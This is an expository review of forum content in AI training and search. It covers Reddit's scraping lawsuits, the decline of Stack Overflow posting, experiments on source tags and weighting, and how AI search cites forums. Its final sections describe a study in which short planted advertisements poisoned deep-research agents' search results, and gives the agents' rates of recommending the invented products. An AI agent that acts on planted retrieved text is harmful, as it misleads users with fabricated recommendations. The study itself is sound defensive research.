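In its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company used bots to copy its posts to train Claude. It makes five claims under California law, including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to a state court in San Francisco (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

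That decision settles only where the case continues. The court stated in its order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but it relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer. The choice of law still matters a lot because AI companies have defended training on books as fair use, which is a defence against copyright claims but not against breach-of-contract claims. If Reddit wins on its contract claim, other platforms could use their terms of service in the same way. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricting data use covered about half of the text in the three training sets, far more than robots.txt did.

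In the second case, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, which collects and sells search results, alleging that they took Reddit posts from Google's results pages (MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). At the end of July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the suit (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

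Mike Masnick objects to Reddit's suit, arguing that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), he had already called the case an attack on open access to the web. He also notes that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's own suit over scraping of its search results, though Google may file it again.

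If Reddit's allegations are true, an AI search tool was getting Reddit posts without a licence and without needing to crawl the site. A count of blocked crawlers would have missed this. As long as Google shows a forum's posts in its results, blocking crawlers on the forum only partly determines what other search tools can use.

### Deleted answers and missing questions

The licence fees go to the platforms, and some contributors objected. After Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, several users deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. The protesters could do little to withdraw their answers, because the Creative Commons licence is irrevocable and many people already had copies of the archive. News reports described only a handful of cases among some 35 million answers, so the direct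 effect on training data was negligible.

Contributors can protest more effectively by leaving. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, which found that photographers on Unsplash, a site for free photographs, uploaded less and left at higher rates after an AI training dataset included their pictures. Photographers who put their names to their work may care more about reuse than people who answer programming questions, but the study shows that AI training itself can drive contributors away.

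The larger change on Stack Overflow is that people ask a chatbot instead of posting on the site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, measured the early part of this shift. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell from around 60,000 to 40,000.

To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially use ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, because the free version was weak at mathematics at the time. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16 per cent on average, and by around 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the true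 effect would be somewhat larger.

New posts received about as many upvotes and downvotes in their first five weeks as earlier ones had, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues infer that ChatGPT replaced good posts as well as poor ones. Votes are weak evidence for this. If readers left too, an unchanged number of votes per post could mean that the remaining posts were better liked. The Java audit also found almost no relationship between votes and security.

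The fall was steepest for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. Posts about CUDA, a system for running calculations on graphics cards, did not decline, probably because interest in AI was growing. The posts that remained in 2023 therefore leaned toward less common tools, for which ChatGPT had less text to learn from. A model may learn more from each of these answers, and the questions resemble the unfamiliar ones that the proposed exchange between forums and AI companies would ask people to answer. But fewer voters know enough about an obscure tool to notice a mistake. Models have improved greatly since then, so the questions that still need a person in 2026 are probably different.

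The fall in posting could also leave a larger share of self-interested posts. Programmers who answer for fun have fewer questions to choose from, while marketers who want chatbots to repeat a brand name have more reason to post. Suppose 2 per cent of a site's posts are promotional and all other posts fall by a quarter. The promotional share then rises to about 2.6 per cent, much less than it would if marketers posted twice as much. Even this small rise may not occur on Reddit, where Burtch and colleagues found no comparable drop in posting in programming communities. They describe these communities as having stronger social ties, which a chatbot can't replace as easily as it can replace an answer.

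## Training experiments on sources and source weighting

If training averages over all the text, every misleading promotional post moves the model's answers slightly, but a model that also picks up signs of which text is dependable may discount some of those posts. Researchers have mostly tested this with small models and artificial data, because retraining a large model dozens of times to isolate the effect of one kind of website would be very expensive.

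### Sources that proved consistent

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that was right before. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset covered 4,000 famous people, most of whom they renamed with random strings of letters.

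1. *Two tags.* The model trained on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the new name. It also trained on questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.
2. *New definitions.* Training continued on definitions of other renamed people, some with each tag, but without any questions about them.
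3. *Test.* The researchers asked the model about these other people.

The model did better on people whose definitions carried the consistent tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The effect was small, but it held on average over 20 repetitions with new tags and names. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion. They used only artificial datasets and describe testing on real training data as an important next step.

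They also tried imperfect tags, where definitions with the good tag agreed with the answers 95 per cent of the time and those with the bad tag 5 per cent. The model then relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad one, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions. If the same happens with real text, a model could give more weight to the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right. The Android expert's nine insecure snippets would be a worrying example.

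Data can be consistent without being true. The good tag had an advantage because the text it marked agreed with the rest of the training data. The many copies of the certificate trick on Stack Overflow also agree with one another, so a model could learn to rely on the places where they appear.

When the researchers asked the model directly who a new name referred to, however, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the consistent one. They could not explain this. The model may have mostly learned to discount the bad tag without learning to favour the good one.

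In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. The experiment put the claims in the prompt, so it does not show how repetition in training affects models. It suggests, however, that a preference for credible sources offers limited protection against a widely repeated error.

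### Writers who share a style

Most training text has no tag, but a model may be able to tell dependable writers from others by how they write. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent them as a group, or "persona". The wording of a question can then push the model toward a truthful or an untruthful persona.

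One experiment tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Using only the model's internal activity while it processed a question, a simple classifier predicted better than chance whether its answer would be true.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The test questions were about unrelated facts, so Alpaca could not answer them just by recalling the training answers. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

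| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 15 | 45 |

Training on trivia questions did not produce the large improvement on TruthfulQA, so practice at answering questions does not explain it. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so part of the improvement may come from the shortcut of answering "no". On the other set of misconceptions, the five-point gain is well within the margin of error, but the 23-point fall after training on false answers is not. The effects of training on false answers may therefore carry over to new subjects more easily than the effects of training on true ones.

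In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested what the persona depends on by training tiny models from scratch on arithmetic by four invented writers. In one version, two writers were usually right about every operation and two were usually wrong. In the other, each writer was right about different operations. In the first version, a classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, but these predictions were less accurate in the second.

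Answer platforms probably resemble the second version more than one would like. A Java specialist may give poor medical advice, and the Stack Overflow users who disabled certificate checks also wrote working code. A persona based on style would also be easy to imitate, as the suspicious skincare comment on Reddit shows.

### Sounding sure

An expert's confidence usually reflects what the expert knows, but a model could learn to express confidence regardless of what it knows. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined this in open models with public training data in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked each model a question and then asked for the probability that its answer was correct.

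For each question, the researchers searched the training data for ten documents with wording similar to the question and answer, and ten with wording similar to the request for a probability. They then estimated how much each document influenced the probability the model stated. To do this, they compared how training on the document would change the model with how training on the model's own response would change it. The more similar the two changes, the greater the estimated influence.

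In OLMo2-7B, the documents about the subject were more influential than the documents about confidence in about 59% of comparisons (a win-to-loss ratio of 1.42). In OLMo2-13B, they were more influential in about 44% (a ratio of 0.78). Some of the most influential documents for the larger model were unrelated to the question except that they contained a word like "confidence".

This fits the worry that models learn how experts sound separately from what experts know, but the evidence is modest. Xia and colleagues did not retrain a model without the documents, and they acknowledge that such estimates can poorly predict the effects of retraining. They also measured a stated probability, which differs from the assured tone of a popular forum answer. The difference between the two models could have many causes besides size.

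### Forum errors in model-written code

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, put security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT and ran an automatic scanner on 108 snippets of code from each. The scanner flagged 302 vulnerabilities in the Stack Overflow code and 248 in ChatGPT's, which is about 18 per cent fewer but still more than two per snippet. If models copied forum errors directly, the two totals should be about the same.

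In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 would point out vulnerable code in Stack Overflow questions. The models did so in only 12.6 to 40 per cent of cases, but their warnings often explained the causes and fixes in more detail than the replies on Stack Overflow.

These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about a chatbot in 2026. Neither study can establish that the flaws came from the forum. Insecure code is also common in tutorials and published software, and anyone asked about certificate errors might suggest the same shortcut. Testing the forum's effect would require training two otherwise identical models, one without the forum's insecure answers.

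### Why a source tag can help

A source tag is a label, such as a web domain, that developers place in front of a document during training. Suppose that a fifth of the training text about certificate errors comes from manuals, where 95 per cent of the advice is safe, and the rest comes from a forum, where 30 per cent is. A model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Without tags, the best it can do is to give safe advice the probability

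$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.43$$

With source tags, the model can learn that the probability of safe advice is 0.95 in the manuals and 0.30 on the forum. Its average loss on the choice between safe and unsafe advice then falls from 0.68 to 0.53. Training therefore rewards the model for using the source tags, even though no one has labeled either source as better.

But lower loss doesn't guarantee better advice. A user's question normally arrives without a tag, and a model that has to guess the source may return to something like 0.43. The tags separate the two sources without giving either more weight. For the tags to improve advice, developers have to put a good source's tag in front of the user's question, or the model has to learn to favour good sources without one.

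### Junk biographies and domain names

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether tags help a model remember facts. They generated short biographies of invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and measured how many bits of this information a model could store. Small models similar to GPT-2 stored about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after 100.

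They then mixed useful biographies with junk. The useful biographies made up one eighth of the text and covered people who each appeared 100 times. The junk made up the rest and was drawn from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or never. Adding the junk cut the amount the model stored from the useful biographies by a factor of 20. For example, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million useful bits instead of about 100 million.

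Adding the same special marker to every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, or about 50 million bits in the example. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the marker removed the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn by itself which domains are rich in knowledge.

The experiment shows that tags help a model ignore rarely repeated facts, but it did not test whether they help it ignore errors in forum answers. The junk biographies were as true as the useful ones and counted as junk only because they were repeated too rarely to be worth storing. A popular mistake appears many times, so it would count as useful knowledge under this definition. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the junk with endlessly repeated facts about only 1,000 people, the useful people's share of the model's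 memory did not shrink.

### Tags on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested domain tags on ordinary web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with its domain, and the model had to predict only the text after it. They left the tags out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A model trained without this last stage scored more than five points lower on untagged tests than one trained normally.

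Their main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text. The scores are averages over ten standard tests.

| Tag on each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 50 per cent more text | 56.7 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Domain, replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Tagged training thus matched ordinary training with a third less text. Gao and colleagues also found gains with models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though they trained the largest on only half as much text. They ran each experiment once. Each test had about 1,000 questions, so the chance selection of questions could move an average score by roughly half a point. A one-point gain at a single model size would therefore not be very convincing without the gains at the other sizes.

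The random strings worked as well as real domain names, so the benefit did not depend on Wikipedia's reputation, only on marking which documents came from the same source. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the text better regardless of its quality. On TruthfulQA, the test that comes closest to measuring reliability, tags raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but 50 per cent more text raised it to 37.8, so the improvement may have little to do with sources.

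Adding a tag before the question had a clearer effect. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 with the tag "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, 54.7 with no tag, and 53.6 with a tag for the message board 4chan. This is decent evidence that the model had learned to associate sources with different kinds of answers, so a developer could ask for the style of a good source just by adding a tag, as long as that source really is better on the subject.

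In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method. But when they added full web addresses to 90 per cent of documents throughout training, the model matched the standard one after 60 billion tokens. It scored higher than the standard model when each test question followed five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7), though the advantage almost disappeared without examples (46.9 against 46.7).

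*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports similar evidence from an experiment with artificial grammars, in which tagged training made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. A model that always gets a tag in training has less need to learn to infer these properties from the text. This could be a problem for chatbots, because people often ask them one-line questions.

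*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, suggests that tags need to be specific. Sorting pages into three levels of quality did not raise the average score, and neither did labels from 24 topics and 24 formats. A finer quality score and freely worded labels each raised it from 46.7 to 47.3, and full web addresses raised it the most, to 47.7. However, the end of an address often briefly summarizes the page, which makes the text easier to predict regardless of who wrote it.

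Developers have since used tags in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time and trained on documents labelled with their type, language, domain and source. Its developers evidently considered the tags worthwhile, but that doesn't show how much the tags helped. Tags may also be useful when the right answer depends on location. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models with up to one billion parameters that trained on articles labelled with a web address, country and continent, so that they could tell local facts apart.

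### Giving a source more weight

Unlike a tag, source weighting directly changes how much a source affects training. Developers can multiply each document's loss by a number that depends on its source, or show the model some documents more often than others. On average, both methods update the model in the same direction.

Suppose that the manuals in the earlier example contain 20 million tokens and the forum 80 million, and that the developer wants to train on 100 million tokens with half from each. The model then sees each manual 2.5 times on average, and five eighths of the forum. Alternatively, the developer can use everything once and multiply the losses by 2.5 and 0.625. The probability of safe advice rises from 0.43 to

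$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.625$$

To reach 0.90, the manuals would have to make up 92 per cent of the text, which means repeating them 4.6 times and dropping nine tenths of the forum. Research cited in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating text up to four times does almost no harm, but the benefit shrinks after that. A developer with only a few good pages on a subject therefore cannot make up for a large amount of bad text just by repeating them.

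### How Olmo 3 chose its mix

Developers rarely know what share of a source's advice is safe, so they choose source weights by experiment. *Olmix* describes the method used for Olmo 3.

1. *Train many small models.* Each has 30 million parameters and trains on three billion tokens with a different, randomly chosen mix. Ettinger and colleagues trained about five of these proxy models for each category of text. One takes roughly a two-millionth of the calculations of the largest Olmo 3 model.
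2. *Test them.* The developers measure how well each small model predicts the reference answers on a set of tests.
3. *Fit a formula for each test.* The formula $\hat f_i(p)$ predicts the loss on test $i$ from the mix $p$, where $p_j$ is the share of text from category $j$.
4. *Find the best mix.* A computer search looks for the shares that solve

$$\min_p\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j R \le k N_j$$

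where $n$ is the number of tests, $R$ is the total number of training tokens, $N_j$ is the number available in category $j$, and $k$ is the most times that any category may repeat.

For Olmo 3, $k$ was between about 4 and 7. The pool contained only 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so they could make up at most 2.3 to 4.0 per cent of the training text, however much they helped. The final mix is compared with the pool below, using pool shares and average copies calculated from the published token counts.

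| Type of text | Share of the pool | Share of the mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Mathematics and code gained the most. Wikipedia, which many people would rank among the most reliable sources, kept about the same tiny share it had in the pool.

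Small models ranked the different mixes much as somewhat larger ones did. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.89 between models with at least 15 million parameters and models with one billion. With one million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. In a later test with 64 categories, a one-billion-parameter model trained on their best mix matched the performance of one trained on the unadjusted pool in about a third of the training steps. The largest models in these comparisons had one billion parameters, while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion.

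### What the tests reward

The search gives a source more weight only if the source improves the test scores. *Olmix* used 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense questions. If a source taught the model to keep certificate checks on but didn't help it predict the reference solutions, the search would not give the source more weight for that.

The weights can still favour reliable sources on subjects that the tests cover. Olmo 3's developers included medical exam questions in their evaluation, so a source that teaches correct textbook medicine could get more weight. The best mix of sources changed when they switched to tests that emphasised general questions, mathematics or code. Adding tests of secure programming would presumably change the mix again.

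*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests a method that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions. In experiments with more than 500 models, the method matched the DCLM filter's scores with less than half the computing power. But models trained on pages chosen for the standard tests lost some of their broader abilities. Pages chosen to match 39 other tests produced a more rounded model that still did well on the standard ones.

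Adding a security test would not be enough for a filter that selects pages by their similarity to test questions. An insecure answer about certificates is about as similar to a question about certificates as a secure one, so the filter would select both. The mixing method has an advantage because it relies on how a trained model behaves rather than on how similar a page is to the test. It still needs good tests, such as one that checks whether the model refuses to copy an answer from a dubious source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tests this, but with documents in the prompt rather than in the training data.

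### One weight for a whole site

The most obvious objection to source weights is that good and bad answers often appear on the same site. In the Java audit, Stack Overflow answers about encrypted connections were insecure far more often than those about asymmetric encryption. Halving the site's weight would halve the weight of both groups and leave the share of insecure answers in each unchanged. In the example with the manuals, reaching 90 per cent safe advice meant losing nine tenths of the forum's answers, safe and unsafe alike.

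Olmo 3's weights for web pages depend on topic and classifier score, not on the site, though blocklists exclude spam and adult material. A supplement seller's page and a hospital's page about the same drug would count equally if the classifier gave them similar scores.

*Learn2Discern*, a 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues on how models judge sources, pairs altered answers with real news outlets. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), *Learn2Discern* identifies a core limitation of overall source ratings, which is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. For example, a newspaper can be excellent on elections and poor on nutrition.

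Finer labels are one possible solution. *Beyond URLs* suggests that specific tags help more than broad ones, and a forum could supply the topic, the age of the answer and whether a moderator had verified the writer's profession. But each extra label leaves less text per group, which makes it harder to estimate how useful each group is. With five proxy models per category, as for Olmo 3, weighting 10,000 sites separately would take 50,000 small models.

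### Rare expertise

Another objection is that weighting may exclude the writing of people who know things that few others do. A specialist on an unusual disease may write on a small site that doesn't improve any benchmark score. Tests with proxy models would give no reason to keep the site, and a filter that favours popular styles might remove it first.

In the biography experiments, when seven eighths of the mixture was junk, the model's storage of useful facts fell to a third for facts that appeared 300 times and to a twentieth for those that appeared 100 times. Cutting a source's weight to a third could therefore cut what the model remembers from it to about a seventh. Real facts also appear on other sites, which softens the effect, but rare expertise has fewer copies elsewhere.

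Two results make the objection less serious. Gao and colleagues found that tags worked slightly better when they covered rare domains as well as common ones, so small sites can still help a model trained on them. Larger models also need less filtering. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of the web to keep rose from the top 3 per cent for models trained with $10^{20}$ calculations to the top 30 per cent at $10^{23}$. The last figure is extrapolated from smaller runs, but if it is roughly right, large developers can keep many more unusual sites without making their models worse.

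None of these experiments looked at experts who disagree with the majority. A benchmark with one accepted answer per question would count a correct minority view as an error, as would a source weight that rewards agreement with the accepted answer. But most people who reject the accepted answer are wrong, so a developer cannot solve this by favouring dissenters.

### Correcting a model afterwards

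Perhaps none of this matters much, because developers train their models further after pretraining, often on answers that people or programs have checked. In support of this view, Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only 20 per cent of TruthfulQA, or about 160 questions, worked as well as using 80 per cent. If the model has already learned the truth from some of its sources, a small amount of checked data can make it much more likely to give true answers.

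This would probably help with the certificate trick, since a model that also trained on security guides only needs to favour their advice over the popular shortcut. It would help much less with a question that only sellers have answered, such as how two grey-market peptides compare, because there may be no better source to learn from.

Later training also depends on what the checkers can detect. A program that runs the code and confirms that the error is gone would accept the certificate trick, as the voters did, unless the test included a fake server with a bad certificate. Fine-tuning on false answers had at least as strong an effect as fine-tuning on true ones, so checked data that still contains popular mistakes could make a model worse.

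Xia and colleagues also found that later training made some models' stated confidence depend more on documents about the subject and made others' depend less. Gao and colleagues did not study how source tags interact with later training, so it is unclear how much of a tag's benefit would remain in a finished chatbot.

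## Tests of AI search: forum posts as cited evidence

In May 2024, someone searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a short answer that a language model writes from web pages. One suggestion was to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* attributes the idea to a Reddit comment from 11 years earlier, which Futurism's *In Deep Dish* calls almost certainly a joke.

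The mistake could have happened even if no model had been trained on the joke. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's explanation of the episode, describes a model that works with the search engine's ranking systems and bases its answers on the pages they find. The thread's title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", closely matched the search. The comment had only eight upvotes, according to an article reposted on downes.ca, so an answer doesn't need a high score to reach Google's users.

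The joker had nothing to sell, but people who do can influence AI search answers the same way. A new post can affect answers within hours, as soon as a search engine indexes it.

Google blamed some of its errors on "data voids", subjects that few serious pages cover. For example, searches for how many rocks to eat turned up a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on user-generated content that could mislead. Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews* cites data from BrightEdge, a search-marketing firm, showing that Reddit and Quora almost disappeared from the answers. By June, Fortune (2024) could no longer get an AI Overview for searches about pizza and glue.

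### How often AI search cites forums

The most widely quoted citation counts come from marketing companies, which benefit when clients think Reddit is important. Axios reports one by Profound, covering more than a billion citations in September and October 2025. Reddit received 6.3 per cent of Perplexity's citations, 2.3 per cent of those in AI Overviews and 1.2 per cent of ChatGPT's. Its ChatGPT share was down from 1.8 per cent in June, but Reddit was the second most cited site there.

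Academic counts vary even more. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent 55,393 trending American searches to Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. Reddit received 0.87 per cent of the citations. Each overview cited about eight pages, so at most about 7 per cent of the overviews cited Reddit.

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about American home internet between June and September 2026. Reddit received 13 per cent of Gemini's citations, while 64 per cent of ChatGPT's went to internet providers' own websites. Chen and Koudas used small versions of the models through an API, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

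The remaining counts come from two papers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* put questions from Reddit's advice communities to two OpenAI models, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers four AI search tools.

| Questions | AI search tool | Reddit's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | Google AI Overviews | 0.9% |
| Home internet (Chen and Koudas) | Gemini | 13% |
| Personal advice (*The Wisdom of the Loudest*) | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | 0.4% |
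| 712 questions (*Synthetic Sources?*) | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | 1.6% |

The subject of the question probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues also counted Quora, YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, which together with Reddit received 14.2 per cent of citations in AI Overviews. The combined share was 9 per cent for climate, 11 per cent for health and 26 per cent for shopping. But more than half of the searches were about sports, and only 23 of the overviews were about shopping, so the overall average is a poor guide to product recommendations.

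The sources cited also depend on the product. On advice questions, the OpenAI models mostly cited institutions such as tax authorities and health services. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that in Chinese-language AI search, news media, industry portals, social media and independent creators together received about 69 per cent of citations, while companies' own sites received 12.9 per cent.

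These shares also go out of date quickly. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and measured how well citations in one fortnight predicted citations in another. For ChatGPT, one fortnight's citations accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in another's when the two were two weeks apart, but only 14 per cent when they were ten weeks apart.

Citation counts can also miss text that a model read but did not cite. In the home internet study, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It often consulted Reddit threads but seldom cited them. A Reddit thread's odds of being cited were 0.30 times those of other pages at the same position in the search results. If another page had a 50 per cent chance of being cited, the thread had about a 23 per cent chance.

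### How Reddit's search tool chooses comments

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* is mainly an audit of Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, which summarises discussions and quotes some of the comments. The researchers turned posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 questions and asked each one three times. They then compared the quoted comments with others in the same threads.

Score was the strongest predictor of whether the tool quoted a comment. The median quoted comment outscored 91 per cent of its thread, compared with 45 per cent for the median unquoted comment. Quoted comments had also arrived earlier, typically 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. The writer's karma made no clear difference overall.

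About 92 per cent of quoted comments replied directly to the original post, compared with 53 per cent of all comments. Like Dolma's filters, this pattern puts corrections at a disadvantage, so the tool would tend to quote the certificate trick and leave out the warning underneath it.

This is the best evidence from a live product that votes affect what an AI tool selects, but it doesn't prove that the tool uses scores directly. A comment that answers the question well may earn more votes and also be easier to quote. When the researchers tested this explanation, the link with score remained.

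The tool also favoured formal comments over personal stories, and then removed most of the personal language that remained. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the quoted comments but only 0.06 per cent of the finished answers. Removing these words can make one person's experience sound like expert advice, as it would if "I turned off the check and it worked for me" became "turn off the check".

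### The same pages for many questions

Reddit Answers searches only Reddit, but deep-research agents search the whole web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether this broader search protects agents from a single bad post. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a dating app. They chose topics where people rely on forums and manipulation could be profitable.

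The researchers ran the questions through three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o-mini. User-generated pages, including Wikipedia, made up 16.7 to 23.4 per cent of the URLs the agents retrieved. For commercial products, the researchers could see only citations. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1 per cent), but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4 per cent). It is unclear whether OpenAI's product rarely retrieved such pages or retrieved them but cited other sources.

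A page that appears for many questions can influence many answers. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a recurrence score:

$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{n_u}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of related questions in a set, and $n_u$ is the number for which the agent retrieves page $u$. A page retrieved for 4 of 16 questions therefore scores 0.25. One YouTube video scored 1, because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

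The number of user-generated pages that recurred depended heavily on the topic. For questions about cancelling a contract with Comcast, an American cable company, STORM found 48 that appeared at least twice. For weight-loss supplements it found only one, perhaps because health authorities' websites filled the results.

A page with a high score may still have no influence, because the agent may give it too little weight or the search results can change. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues targeted the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often for each topic. OmniThink never retrieved its target for the product comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain why.

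### A simulated advertisement

That experiment tested what would happen if someone added a short advertisement to a frequently retrieved page. Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short extract from one page. They did not post anything online. In one run, Co-STORM recommended a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist and cited the Reddit page whose extract the software had altered.

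Let $E$ mean that the search returned the altered page, and $M$ that the finished report mentioned the invented name. No report mentioned the name unless the search had returned the page, so

$$P(M) = P(E)\,P(M \mid E)$$

where $P(M \mid E)$ is the chance of a mention once the search has returned the page.

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report mentioned the name, if returned | Report mentioned the name, all runs |
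|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the agents cited the planted text in 38 to 51 per cent of reports. Those figures, from the third column, are rates of mentions rather than citations, and they count only runs where the search returned the page. Over all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports mentioned the invented name, which is still a high rate for a planted text of 13 words.

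In another version, the agents received entire Reddit threads, and the advertisement made up at most 4 per cent of the text they retrieved. They still mentioned the invented name in 30 to 53 per cent of the runs where the search returned an altered thread.

When the search returned the altered page, Co-STORM mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 67 per cent of reports and STORM in 100 per cent. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30 per cent for Co-STORM and 0 per cent for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more likely to discount unknown cryptocurrencies. Each rate comes from a small number of runs.

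After the r/biohackers moderators complained about hidden advertising, Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions about supplements, most of them drawn from Reddit. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of the reports, or 10 per cent. These questions were more varied than the earlier ones, and the search returned the altered page for only about a fifth of them.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack the live commercial products, because doing so would have meant publishing false information on the real web. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The simulation also assumes that moderators leave the advertisement up and that the search engine indexes it. The results are therefore good evidence of a weakness in how these agents work, but they do not show how often today's products recommend things because of hidden advertising.

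### Which sources models believe

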